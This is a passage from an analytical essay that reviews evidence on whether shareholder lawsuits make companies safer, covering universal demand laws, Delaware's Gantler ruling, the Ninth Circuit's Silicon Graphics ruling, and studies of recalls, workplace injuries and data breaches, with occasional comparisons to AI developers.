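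Pitman allowed the investors to file an amended complaint, but they appear to have given up. A Mondaq review of securities rulings from early 2026 describes what seems to be the same decision and reports that the lead plaintiff chose not to amend. According to the review, the challenges to 13 of the 15 statements failed, some because the statements were harmless in context and others because the company's risk warnings had covered the danger it supposedly hid. CrowdStrike also won an appeal in May 2026, when the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against a different group of plaintiffs, apparently airline passengers. If the investors have indeed stopped, CrowdStrike will have paid legal fees but no damages in the shareholder case over one of the largest software failures ever.

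### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Risk warnings usually protect a company, but they can mislead investors if they present an existing problem as only a possibility. In an older case that Thrash discussed, the trading firm Van der Moolen had warned investors about regulatory risk when it allegedly knew, or was recklessly ignoring, that its employees were breaking stock exchange rules. A New York court held that such a warning could be fraudulent.

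The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this reasoning to two technology companies. According to JD Supra, Alphabet, Google's parent, had said that privacy problems "could" occur when it already knew of a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. Facebook's investors made a similar argument about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on about 87 million users without proper authorisation. They said Facebook had presented the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility after it had already happened.

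Equifax's warning that its systems "could be vulnerable" passed the same test because the company was not knowingly concealing a current breach. Its investors replied that it had known its systems were *highly* vulnerable, but Thrash thought the difference would not mislead a reasonable investor. Under his reading, a company can describe a 30% chance of a breach and a 1% chance in the same words. In the earlier example of a disaster whose real probability was 3%, a statement that disaster "could" happen would be true but would give investors almost no help in pricing the shares.

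The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision but dropped the case in late 2024, saying it should not have taken it, and decided nothing about the rule. The Ninth Circuit's ruling still stands, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. On February 27, 2026, nearly eight years after the scandal, the trial judge held that investors could pursue part of their suit against Facebook's parent, now called Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026). Alphabet settled the Google+ case.

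In a separate derivative suit, shareholders accused Meta's directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations, and of agreeing to pay the FTC $5 billion partly to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion. The case reached trial in July 2025, which oversight claims rarely do, and settled for $190 million after one day of testimony. Insurers will pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The money goes to Meta, less lawyers' fees of up to 30%, PPC Land reported, so the company will keep at least $133 million. As at Boeing, the suit reduced the company's losses, and the settlement spared most of the defendants from testifying.

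The rule about risks that have already occurred probably helps outsiders more than most of securities law. If a company promptly admits that hackers have taken customers' data, those customers can change their passwords or freeze their credit. Honesty with investors directly limits the harm, as it might have done at Boeing between the two crashes.

But the rule applies only to what a company knows. Thrash held that Equifax had no duty to disclose the breach before discovering it, although better monitoring would have revealed the intruders much sooner. A company worried only about this liability would have little reason to improve its monitoring. Customers, regulators and the cost of a breach give companies better reasons to do so.

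### Whether companies spent more afterwards

Researchers have studied how companies respond to breaches more closely than how they respond to lawsuits. Studies usually compare the change at companies that were attacked with the change over the same period at companies that were not. This removes trends that affect all companies, such as the general growth in security spending.

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) used about 200 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 to compare 1,435 organisations that had suffered a breach with 87,628 that had not. After a breach, the probability that an organisation advertised a cybersecurity job in a given month rose by about two percentage points. The effect was strongest three months after the announcement and did not appear when the organisation had lost paper records or other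 physical data. The probability of advertising for lawyers or public relations staff rose by about as much.

The effect of a breach on security hiring is small. In the raw figures, breached organisations advertised 31% more security jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but they also advertised 26% more jobs overall. Job advertisements don't cover outside contractors or training for existing staff, so the true response may be larger.

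Only listed companies face securities class actions like those brought against Equifax, so the study's comparison of listed and private organisations is particularly useful. After a breach, private organisations clearly increased their security hiring, while the result for listed companies was less clear. Listed companies increased their legal and public relations hiring by more than private ones did. If the threat of shareholder suits strongly encouraged better security, one would expect something closer to the reverse. The evidence is weak, though, because only 7.6% of the breached organisations (about 109) were listed, and listed companies differ from private ones in many other ways.

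Bana and colleagues also found that organisations shifted their hiring towards security when news coverage and internet searches about a breach rose sharply. Pincus had complained that securities suits keep an accident in the news for years, which on this evidence could be an advantage of the suits. But the study measured attention to the breach, and a procedural ruling five years later is unlikely to attract much attention.

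Company accounts show bigger changes. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matched listed American companies hit by 338 attacks between 2014 and 2025 with similar companies that had not been attacked. Two quarters after an attack, selling, general and administrative costs were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been, or an extra $35 million for a company that normally spends $500 million a quarter. The value of property and equipment, which includes computer hardware, was about 4% higher.

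These costs are a poor measure of security spending because they include legal fees and public relations as well as repairs. A shareholder suit would raise them even if the company fixed nothing. The results also differed by type of attack. Data breaches led companies to borrow and invest, while ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, mainly reduced earnings.

Ransomware victims, however, bought a wider range of protection. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 organisations attacked in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detecting an attack or recovering from one, each organisation's products covered.

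| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.54 functions | 2.42 functions |
| Organisations not attacked | 1.51 functions | 1.93 functions |

The attack therefore accounts for an increase of roughly half a function out of five. Victims also bought more security products in total, but that difference could be due to chance. The purchases may be too small to show up in a large company's accounts. Shareholder suits are unlikely to explain much of the change, since the researchers did not limit their sample to listed companies.

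None of these studies separates the effect of a lawsuit from that of the breach, and there seems to be no estimate of the lawsuit's own effect on security spending. A company that has just been hacked has other reasons to spend, including an obvious vulnerability to fix and customers who may leave. There is even less research on whether companies have fewer breaches afterwards. Bana and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that security investments made before an incident reduced failures more than those made in response to one. A deterrent would therefore need to influence companies that have not yet been hacked.

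Most of those companies have little reason to expect a shareholder suit. Listed companies lose only about 0.3% of their value after a typical breach, according to a 2019 review that Bana and colleagues cite, and only a few catastrophic incidents cause much larger losses. *Data Breach Securities Class Actions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that share prices take 46 days on average to return to their earlier level. Without a large fall in the price, lawyers have little to claim. Companies can also reduce the fall without improving their security. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), cited by Bana and colleagues, found that listed companies time their breach announcements for days when other news is likely to distract investors.

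There is better evidence for laws that require companies to disclose breaches than for shareholder suits. American states adopted such laws between 2002 and 2018. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies were more likely to increase their security investment, and to have a cybersecurity officer, after the laws took effect. Yet Greenwood and Vaaler (2021) found no fall in the number or size of breaches. The extra investment may have achieved little, or the laws may have hidden a real improvement by revealing breaches that companies would previously have kept quiet.

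Comparing breached companies that investors sued with those they did not sue would not isolate the effect of the lawsuits. Lawyers choose the cases with the largest share price falls and the most embarrassing failures, and those companies have the most to fix whether or not anyone sues. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying changes in the law that made only some companies harder to sue.

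## Laws that made directors harder to sue

Universal demand laws require shareholders to ask the board to act before bringing any derivative suit. About half of the American states have adopted them, beginning with Georgia in 1989. Researchers have compared companies in these states with companies in the others and found that the protected companies recalled fewer products, took longer to recall them and had less safe workplaces. But other researchers found that the laws hardly changed the number of derivative suits, so it is unclear what these comparisons measured.

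The laws apply only to derivative suits, such as those against the directors of Massey and Boeing. They do not restrict securities class actions, such as those over BP's oil spill and the Equifax breach. Studies of the laws can show whether companies become less careful when their directors are harder to sue, but they do not directly test the effect of event-driven suits.

### Asking the board first

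Most states expect a shareholder to begin a derivative suit with a "demand", a request that the board bring the claim itself. Boards seldom agree to sue their own members, so many states excuse shareholders who can show that a demand would be futile, as Boeing's investors did in Delaware.

A universal demand law abolishes that exception, so a shareholder always has to write to the board and usually wait 90 days before suing (Adhikari, Agrawal and Sharma, 2025, *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*). The board can refuse, or appoint a committee that investigates for months. A shareholder can still challenge a refusal in court, but judges nearly always side with the board if most of the directors who made the decision were independent.

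The American Bar Association proposed the rule in its model company statute, which many states copy, to discourage frivolous suits and let boards correct problems without a court case. That is sensible in principle, since a board may fix a dangerous product sooner if it first hears of it in a letter rather than a lawsuit. Supporters can also cite *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018), which found that companies spent more on research and development after the laws passed, and produced more patents that later inventors cited heavily.

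A state's law on suing directors applies to companies incorporated there, even if they operate elsewhere. Two toy makers could run neighbouring factories in Ohio and sell through the same shops, but only the one incorporated in Georgia would have the protection. Differences in local wages or inspectors' strictness are therefore less likely to distort a comparison between companies with and without it.

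### Difference in differences

Researchers usually study these laws as they study data breaches, by comparing changes in two groups of companies. They subtract the change in other states from the change in states that adopted a law, a method called difference in differences. In this invented example, the outcome is annual recalls per 100 companies.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
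| Companies in adopting states | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Companies in other states | 8 | 10 | +2 |

After the law passed, recalls fell from ten to nine in the adopting states but rose by two elsewhere, perhaps because federal regulators had become stricter with everyone. Assuming the adopting states would have had the same increase without the law, they would have had 12 recalls instead of nine. The law's estimated effect is therefore three fewer recalls, or 25%.

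The method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no state had adopted the law. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Suppose that recalls in the adopting states were already falling by one in each period because manufacturers there were switching to less dangerous products. Recalls would have fallen from ten to nine without the law, but the estimate would still be that the law reduced them by three.

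The states adopted their laws in different years, which helps because a single recession or federal reform cannot coincide with all of those dates. But states that adopted early often serve as part of the comparison group for states that adopted later, which can make the results misleading if companies in the early states are still adjusting to their laws.

The risk of suits may not have been constant in the comparison states either. Delaware, the most popular state for incorporation, has no universal demand law. According to Adhikari and colleagues, it made derivative suits easier to bring after the Enron and WorldCom scandals of the early 2000s. If Delaware companies became more careful as a result, companies in the adopting states would look less careful by comparison, even if they had not changed. The difference would still be evidence that derivative suits matter, but it would exaggerate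 the effect of the universal demand laws.

### Fewer and slower recalls

The study closest to the safety question is *So, Sue Me...If You Can!* (*Journal of Marketing*, 2024), which used difference in differences to examine product recalls at thousands of companies over more than 30 years. After a state adopted a universal demand law, companies incorporated there became almost 30% less likely to announce a recall, according to *The Boeing Lesson*, a summary by Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues. Companies that did announce one took about 50% longer to do so, the researchers wrote in The Conversation.

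Their explanation is that a recall costs money immediately, in lost sales and compensation, whereas hiding a defect tends to cost more but later. Managers under pressure to show good short-term results may therefore put off a recall, and the threat of a derivative suit gives them a reason not to. The researchers give the example of Peloton, an exercise machine maker, which insisted for weeks in 2021 that customers had no reason to stop using its treadmills, although dozens of people had been injured and a child had reportedly died. It then recalled the treadmills, and its shares fell 15.8%. The example shows why a manager might delay, but it isn't evidence that a universal demand law caused Peloton's delay.

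Hoffmann and colleagues emphasise managers' fear of personal liability. This part of the explanation is doubtful because insurers usually pay, so managers may worry more about their jobs or about having to testify. According to research cited by Adhikari and colleagues, derivative suits lead to changes in corporate governance more often than to a payment.

The researchers also found that the laws had a 10% weaker effect on recalls at companies with a high proportion of institutional owners, such as pension funds. The effect was 11% weaker at companies that paid a lot of attention to customers, which the researchers measured by analysing the wording of financial disclosures. They suggest that companies seek more long-term institutional investors and put marketing executives on their boards.

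These differences are small, and neither remedy comes close to replacing the lost threat of a suit. If 10% means a tenth of the original effect, a company with many institutional owners would still be about 27% less likely to announce a recall, instead of 30%. If the researchers' explanation is right, their proposal that legislators restore the futility exception for consumer safety suits would do more. Shareholders could then bring those suits again without asking the board first.

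### Whether customers were in more danger

The researchers tested whether recalls fell because companies were making fewer dangerous products, and found no improvement in product quality or operations that could explain the drop. But outsiders can't easily measure product quality, and often the best evidence that a product is dangerous is the recall itself.

The delays are more persuasive. Better manufacturing would reduce the number of recalls, but there's no obvious reason why it would make the remaining ones slower. (It might if companies had eliminated the obvious defects and only the subtle ones were left, but that seems a stretch.)

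Some of the missing recalls may have been unnecessary, and this possibility is harder to rule out. A company that fears a lawsuit may recall a product over a trivial fault. If universal demand laws stopped only recalls like these, customers lost nothing. A simple count of recalls gives a misprinted label the same weight as a cot that collapses. Data on customers' injuries could show whether the laws also stopped necessary recalls, because injuries should rise if companies are leaving dangerous products on sale.

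*Shareholder litigation rights and ESG controversies* (2022) reports that environmental, social and governance controversies fell by about 41% after states adopted the laws. It argues that managers who worry less about lawsuits prefer a quiet life and avoid contentious projects. But a recall is itself bad publicity, so companies that did not disclose defects would also have fewer controversies. The drop is consistent with companies becoming safer or more secretive, so it does not necessarily contradict the recall study.

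If the 30% figure is right, some customers probably kept using dangerous products for longer. But the figure is weak evidence about how much companies invest in operational safety, because a company recalls a product only after designing, making and selling it. The AI equivalent of a recall would be promptly withdrawing a faulty model, which is valuable but different from spending more on testing before release.

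### Injuries at work

Employee injuries are a more direct measure of how carefully a company operates. *Shareholder litigation and workplace safety* (Gong, Guo and Wang, 2023) used the universal demand laws to study these injuries and found that workplaces became less safe when derivative suits became harder to bring.

Wang (2021) reached the same conclusion in a chapter of a University of Alabama dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*. The chapter should not count as an independent finding, because Guo was one of Wang's advisers and it is probably an earlier version of the work they published with Gong.

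Shareholder suits could affect workplace injuries because accidents reduce a company's value even when insurance pays the injured workers. American employers must pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, generally through insurance, so an injured worker doesn't need to sue. But accidents also stop production, raise future premiums and can lead to fines. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) cites an estimate that a typical increase in a company's injury rate (one standard deviation) reduces its value by 6.1%. If directors ignored safety law, shareholders can bring a derivative suit to try to recover some of those losses for the company.

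Wang found that the laws harmed safety more at companies with weak governance, and in industries with little competition, few union members or mostly low-skilled workers. This makes sense if lawsuits matter most when nobody else is holding managers to account. Advanced AI developers compete fiercely and employ highly skilled people, so on this evidence their workplaces would be among the least affected. But Wang's results concern employees, and the worst AI accidents could hurt people outside the company who have no union or employer to protect them.

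Shareholders may not want companies to prioritize safety. In another chapter of the dissertation, Wang found that injury rates rose after a company was targeted by activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press for changes. The targeted companies spent less on safety and put more strain on their workers. Freund, Nguyen and Phan (2023), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies' social responsibility scores fell when shareholders became less able to sue, but that lower scores made companies more valuable. If cutting safety spending benefits shareholders, they have little reason to object until an accident makes the cuts expensive.

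### Whether the laws reduced lawsuits at all

These safety findings all depend on the laws having made directors less afraid of being sued. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The need to validate exogenous shocks* by assembling a dataset of derivative suits against American listed companies. They found that universal demand laws did not meaningfully change the number of suits between 1996 and 2015.

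They also used difference in differences, allowing for permanent differences between companies and for whatever happened in each industry each year. Toynbee, who wrote *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* with three others, explains in a summary of the research that derivative suits were rare in the adopting states both before and after the laws. Some states seemed to show an effect, but apparently because the parallel trends assumption failed, as in the example where recalls were already falling.

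Toynbee also gives reasons to expect little effect. Shareholders can still sue after the board refuses, by arguing that the refusal was improper, and some states do not enforce the requirement. Legislatures generally adopted it as part of a long revision of company law, and few people seem to have thought it important.

If the laws did not reduce suits, the recall and injury results need another explanation. Managers might have wrongly believed that they were safer from suits. That belief could have changed their behavior for a while, but over 20 years their lawyers would probably have noticed the mistake.

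Donelson and colleagues also considered this possibility. They looked for changes in accounting, voluntary disclosure, executive pay and corporate governance, where managers who felt safer from lawsuits might behave differently. They found some changes, but these disappeared after small adjustments to the statistical model, and many had begun before the laws took effect. They did not test recalls or workplace injuries, so those results could still be sound. But both safety studies appeared in journals after this critique and still assume that the laws reduced litigation risk.

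Chance is another possible explanation. Toynbee counted more than 20 recent papers in accounting and finance that had used universal demand laws as a natural experiment. If 20 researchers each test a different outcome that the laws don't affect, and each test has the usual 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one researcher will find an effect. Journals are more likely to publish that finding than the null results.

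The size of the recall result is also difficult to explain. Suppose one company in 100 faces a derivative suit each year, and a law reduces that to one in 200. Few of those suits would be about safety, because derivative suits brought on their own most often concern matters such as excessive pay, mergers or deals with insiders. Such a small change in risk seems unlikely to stop almost a third of recalls. But a manager who knows about a dangerous defect is much more likely to be sued than an average manager, and so has more to gain from protection.

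### What can be said for the laws as an experiment

The critique also has limits. When suits are rare, even a large reduction is hard to detect, so a statistically insignificant result does not prove that the laws had no effect. The critique's data begin in 1996, seven years after Georgia adopted its law, and do not include earlier suits against companies that were already protected by then. It therefore tests only the later adopters. The recall study, by contrast, covers more than 30 years.

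Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion about suits. Adhikari and colleagues cite Appel, and Houston, Lin and Xie, who estimated that the laws cut a company's annual chance of a derivative suit by as much as half. They also found that shareholders did not make up for this with more direct suits. The post *Shareholder Protection and the Cost of Capital* (2019) likewise describes the laws as a significant weakening of shareholders' rights. Houston, Lin and Xie found that protected companies had to pay more to raise money, which suggests that investors did not consider the laws trivial.

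*Universal demand laws and stakeholders* (2024) adds that auditors charged lower fees after the laws passed. Auditors have their own reasons to watch a client's litigation risk, and they may have charged less because they thought it had fallen. But the quality of financial reporting did not appear to decline, so this finding does not support the view that the laws made companies careless.

The most useful reply comes from Adhikari and colleagues' study of directors and officers who sold shares in their own companies between 1996 and 2013. After universal demand laws took effect, insiders at affected companies timed their sales better. Compared with insiders at other companies, they avoided an additional loss of about 2.6% over the next month and 3.4% over six months. They also sold more shares shortly before disappointing earnings announcements.

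Investors who own at least 10% of a company must also report their trades, but derivative suits do not usually target them. Their trades did not become more profitable, as they should have if some unrelated trend in the adopting states had made trading more profitable for everyone. This suggests that directors and officers were responding to the weaker threat of a suit. Adhikari and colleagues also found that their results remained significant after allowing for the number of earlier studies that had used the same laws.

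The finding on insider trading makes an effect on safety more believable, but directors' and officers' insurance does not cover illegal trading profits, so a director who loses an insider-trading case may have to pay personally. When Boeing settled a suit over its directors' oversight of safety, the directors paid nothing. A director could therefore reasonably worry about insider-trading suits but not about safety suits.

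The effect on insider sales was also stronger at smaller companies and at those that large institutional investors monitored less. The recall and injury studies found similar patterns. A giant listed AI developer with many institutional owners would probably respond less to the threat of a derivative suit than the average company in any of these studies.

The recall study would be more convincing if it included a comparison group like the large shareholders. It could, for example, separate recalls that companies chose to make from recalls that regulators forced on them. If managers were hiding defects, voluntary recalls should have fallen while forced ones held steady or rose. If both fell, safer products or a trend unrelated to lawsuits would be a better explanation.

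Research on how companies handle other bad news gives conflicting results. Adhikari and colleagues cite studies in which companies withheld more bad news once the threat of suits weakened, which fits the slower recalls. But Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues found in *Shareholder Litigation Rights and Stock Price Crash Risk* that sudden collapses in share prices became less likely after the laws. Researchers often blame such collapses on bad news that managers had been holding back, so collapses should have become more common if companies were hiding defects. Adhikari and Zurbruegg worked on both the recall study and the crash study. The two results could both be true if managers became slower to reveal dangerous products but quicker to reveal poor earnings. The results could also be unstable in the way Toynbee warned about.

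The laws provide weak evidence that derivative suits improve safety. The recall and injury findings agree, and the insider trading study suggests that the laws had some effect. But the claim that the laws reduced suits is disputed, and a 30% effect looks too large for a threat that most directors rarely face. The same doubts apply to the laws' supposed benefits, including the extra research and patents.

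Even if the recall study is right, its result does not apply to securities class actions. Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, compared the universal demand laws with a court decision that made class actions harder to bring. Companies volunteered information less often after the court decision but more often after the laws. They attribute the difference to the wider scope of derivative suits, which are not limited to disclosure. They think the laws' effects came mainly from changes in companies' operations, where any effect on safety would have to appear.

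## Court rulings that changed the risk of being sued

Researchers have used two court rulings to study the effects of making it easier or harder for shareholders to sue. In 2009, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a company's officers owe the same duties as its directors. Injuries then fell by about 8% at workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware, compared with similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere. In 1999, a federal appeals court in California made securities class actions much harder to bring. Studies of that ruling are mostly about accounting and disclosure, and none appear to be about accidents.

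### Officers who are not directors

The Delaware case, *Gantler v. Stephens*, was about the proposed sale of a company, First Niles Financial, not about safety. In 2005 the board asked its managers to give two prospective buyers the information they needed. The chief executive, William Stephens, and the treasurer, Lawrence Safarek, never sent it to one of the buyers, which withdrew. The board rejected the other offer and later approved Stephens's plan to take the company private. A shareholder named Gantler sued the directors and Safarek, who was not on the board.

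The Supreme Court let the claims proceed. It described officers' duties as "identical to those of directors" and called this a "matter of first impression" (Skinner, *Fiduciary Incongruity*, 2016). That may overstate the change. The law firm Perkins Coie (2009) pointed out that earlier decisions had already implied the principle, so a well-advised officer may have felt no more exposed than before.

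Massey's charter protected its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware companies could not then give officers the same protection (Mondaq, 2009). Officers are better placed than directors to prevent accidents. Outside directors may meet only a few times a year, and they don't hear about injuries that managers choose not to report.

### What happened to injuries

Shen and colleagues studied the ruling using injury records that employers sent to the federal workplace safety agency between 2006 and 2011. They matched each workplace owned by a company incorporated in Delaware with one in the same industry owned by a company incorporated in another state. The matched workplaces were similar in size, working hours and recent changes in injury rates.

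The average site had 8.1 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, of which 5.8 made the worker miss at least a day or change duties. After the ruling, injuries at Delaware companies' sites fell by 0.64 per 100 workers relative to the matched sites, or 7.8% of the average. The more serious injuries fell by 0.62, or 10.5%.

Almost all of the decline was in serious injuries, which makes it less likely that executives who feared a lawsuit reported fewer injuries without preventing any. Employers report these injuries themselves, but a company that wanted to hide some would presumably start with the minor ones.

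Shen and colleagues also compared different kinds of Delaware company. They were most interested in "risk executives", meaning the heads of risk, compliance, legal affairs and finance.

| Delaware companies | Change in injuries per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| No risk executive on the board | −0.84 |
| At least one risk executive on the board | −0.06 |
| Risk executive off the board, paid more relative to the chief executive | −1.49 |
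| Risk executive off the board, paid less relative to the chief executive | −0.15 |
| Company-wide risk management already in place | −1.75 |
| No company-wide risk management | −0.72 |
| Less financially constrained | −0.94 to −1.29 |
| More financially constrained | +0.08 to +0.14 |

The comparison between risk executives on and off the board is the most convincing. Those on the board already owed a director's duties, so the ruling should have had little effect on them, and injuries at their companies barely changed. The recall study discussed earlier lacked such a comparison. The evidence is still not strong, because only about 15% of the companies had a risk executive on the board, and the difference in injuries of all kinds is significant only at the 10% level.

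Injuries fell more than twice as much at companies that already had a formal system for managing risk across the business as at those without one. Shen and colleagues suggest that officers began to enforce rules that had existed mainly on paper. Boeing's managers had left problems unfixed even after reporting them to the board. Liability might give the officers who run a risk-management system a better reason to use it.

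Financially constrained companies showed no improvement in safety, probably because they couldn't afford to respond to the legal threat with training and protective equipment.

### Reasons to doubt the result

The ruling came in January 2009, during a financial crisis, and the injury data end in 2011. Compared with 2006, the gap between Delaware companies' sites and the matched sites was 0.46 injuries per 100 workers in 2008, before the ruling, and 0.20 in 2009. Both gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap then rose to 1.21 in 2010 and was 1.03 in 2011. The result therefore depends on 2010 and 2011, when companies were recovering from a recession.

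A company that recovers slowly hires fewer inexperienced workers, so it may have fewer injuries. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between Delaware companies and the others in profits, share returns or employment growth around the crisis. But the employment estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with jobs at Delaware companies growing anywhere from about 13 percentage points more slowly to 8 points faster.

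Their second dataset is more reassuring. It rates companies each year up to 2014 and flags those that recently paid substantial penalties for wilful safety violations or had major safety controversies. About 24% of the ratings carried the flag. After the ruling, that share fell by 7.5 percentage points at Delaware companies relative to the others. The drop was 10 points when the researchers left out 2008 to 2010, though it should have been smaller if the financial crisis were responsible. But the flag is a cruder measure than injuries because it depends on regulators and the press noticing a problem.

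The choice of comparison sites may also have skewed the result. In the unmatched data, injury rates were already improving faster at Delaware companies than at others before the ruling. Shen and colleagues therefore chose comparison sites with a similar improvement in 2008, but some of those sites may just have had a lucky year. If their injury rates then rose back to normal, the Delaware sites would look safer by comparison. That should have shown up mainly in 2009, when the gap was small, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

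The result is also less certain than thousands of observations suggest, because only one state's law changed. Anything else that affected Delaware companies in 2010 could have produced the same pattern, and the usual statistical adjustment for similarities among companies in the same state works badly when only one state is affected. The researchers also did not measure whether shareholders sued more officers after the ruling. Donelson and colleagues raised a similar problem with the universal demand laws.

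The study is still some of the most direct evidence that the threat of shareholder lawsuits can prevent accidents. It also fits Gong and colleagues' result, which came from an opposite change in the law. A true effect of 8% is plausible, but a smaller one is more plausible because the ruling mostly confirmed what lawyers already thought.

### Making an officer liable instead of the company

Suppose a company has no insurance and pays $100 million to settle a class action. An officer who owns 0.1% of its shares loses about $100,000. If she had to pay 1% of the settlement herself, she would lose another $1 million. The people who decide on safety bear little of what the company pays, so making them pay personally can deter them with much smaller sums.

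Insurers usually pay in both cases. *Gantler* therefore probably affected officers mainly by making them more likely to be sued, which takes up their time and damages their reputation even if the suit fails.

Some evidence suggests that officers responded. Shen and colleagues cite work by Levy, Shalev and Zur, who found that chief financial officers who did not sit on the board disclosed bad news earlier after the ruling and became more conservative in their financial reporting. This eases the worry that fear of personal liability will lead managers to hide problems. But a dangerous product or an unsafe AI model may be easier to hide than financial results, which are hard to conceal for long.

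*Gantler* does not completely isolate the effect of personal liability. Class actions can also name executives, as the one by Equifax's investors did, and they often lead to derivative suits over the same events. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that these derivative suits tend to name more officers outside the board than the class actions do. The ruling may therefore have made officers more worried about both kinds of suit. It did not increase the amount a company would pay investors after an accident, so the fall in injuries can't show what a larger class settlement would achieve.

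An officer who is personally liable also can't pay more than she owns. If she would lose everything after a $1 billion accident, she has nothing more to lose if the accident costs $100 billion. The threat of liability may make her more careful in general, but it gives her no additional reason to concentrate on the worst accidents, whereas it does give that reason to a company with enough assets to pay.

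### The California ruling

After the 1995 reform act, courts disagreed about how much evidence of intent investors had to include in their complaints. In July 1999 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, interpreted the requirement strictly in a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics. The vote was two to one, according to FindLaw's *Ninth Circuit Puts Teeth in Securties Reform Act Requirements*. The Los Angeles Times (1999) described the decision as "diametrically opposed" to appeals court rulings in New York and Philadelphia.

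After the ruling, class actions fell by 43% in the Ninth Circuit and rose by 14% elsewhere, according to a 2018 study by Crane and Koch summarised in Plausibly Exogenous' *Shareholder Litigation* (2023). If suits in the Ninth Circuit would otherwise have risen by 14% too, the ruling halved them. This large effect makes the ruling a better natural experiment than the universal demand laws, whose effect on lawsuits researchers still dispute.

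*Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that companies became less cautious in their accounting after the 1999 *Silicon Graphics* ruling. The paper explains that a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, *Tellabs*, effectively reversed that ruling and made companies based in the Ninth Circuit easier to sue again. The reversal allows a second test of how the risk of being sued affects companies.

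*Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* (Hopkins, 2012) studied a decision that reduced the risk of class actions in one jurisdiction, apparently the same one. Companies there became more likely to have to correct their accounts. They also reported more revenue of the kind that depends on managers' judgment, and share prices reacted less to surprising revenue figures, as if investors trusted the figures less. This is good evidence that class actions deter the misconduct they are designed to punish.

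Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2019) disagree in part. They found that the weaker threat of lawsuits after the Ninth Circuit's ruling did not lead managers to manipulate earnings excessively. Share prices rose after the ruling at companies with many institutional owners, which fits the objection that settlements are circular. They also found that companies at greater risk of being sued were more likely to leave the stock market. Delisting removes much of a company's exposure to future suits without improving its safety.

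None of this research measured accidents, and no study appears to have used *Silicon Graphics*, *Tellabs* or another legal change in class-action risk to test for effects on injuries, product recalls, pollution or data breaches. The injury records that Shen and colleagues used span the 2007 *Tellabs* ruling, so researchers could check whether injuries fell afterwards at companies based in the western states. The 1999 *Silicon Graphics* ruling would be harder to use because the collapse in technology shares the following year hit California especially hard.

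The Civil Justice Research Initiative's *Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing* (2023) makes a stronger claim, arguing that studies of different periods and types of class action "all find the same thing: class actions deter misconduct". The accounting studies partly support this for companies that mislead investors, but an explosion at a badly run plant or a breach of a badly protected database is a different kind of failure.

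### What companies do when a competitor is sued

The nearest substitute for a study of class actions and accidents is research on how companies respond when investors sue their competitors. Managers may conclude from such a lawsuit that their own company could be next.

Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023), in *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions*, examined what managers told investors after a competitor was sued over its environmental disclosures. The managers talked more about the future and less about the past. This shift was greater at companies that already faced a higher risk of being sued, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Managers Factor Litigation Risk into Their Environmental Disclosure Decisions?*. The managers' companies apparently did not change their environmental practices.

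The shift makes legal sense because a plan to cut emissions by 2030 is much harder to prove false than a claim that a factory cut them last year, and the 1995 law gives many forward-looking statements special protection. But it leaves outsiders with less information about what the company has done. An AI developer could likewise describe the safety tests it plans to run and say less about the results of earlier ones.

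Lawsuits over pollution itself had a very different effect. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 prominent environmental lawsuits against leading companies between 2002 and 2020. Other companies in the same narrow industry cut their releases of toxic chemicals by 16.9% compared with companies in related industries. The heaviest polluters responded most, as did companies whose competitors faced claims about harm to human health. The peer companies made the cuts by changing their operations.

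A 2024 abstract of the same research reports that competitors' financial performance also declined, especially where releases fell most, probably because of the cost of reducing pollution. A prominent lawsuit may also prompt regulators to inspect the whole industry, which could explain part of the reduction. Still, the contrast with Robinson and colleagues' result fits the idea that companies change whatever the lawsuit is about, whether that is managers' statements or pollution.

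Companies that are themselves sued by investors also pay attention to their image. Zhang (2021) found that net social responsibility scores rose by 53% on average after a securities class action, mainly because of community and diversity programmes. The scores fell significantly once the penalties were settled. The programmes were mostly unrelated to safety, and investment that ends with the case is unlikely to make a plant safer for long.

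### Saving for a lawsuit

Companies can also prepare for suits by saving cash. Arena and Julio (2015) found that companies more exposed to securities suits hold more of it, and that sued companies are less likely to raise outside money for their investments. Both behaviors affect how much money is available for safety, though neither finding measures safety spending.

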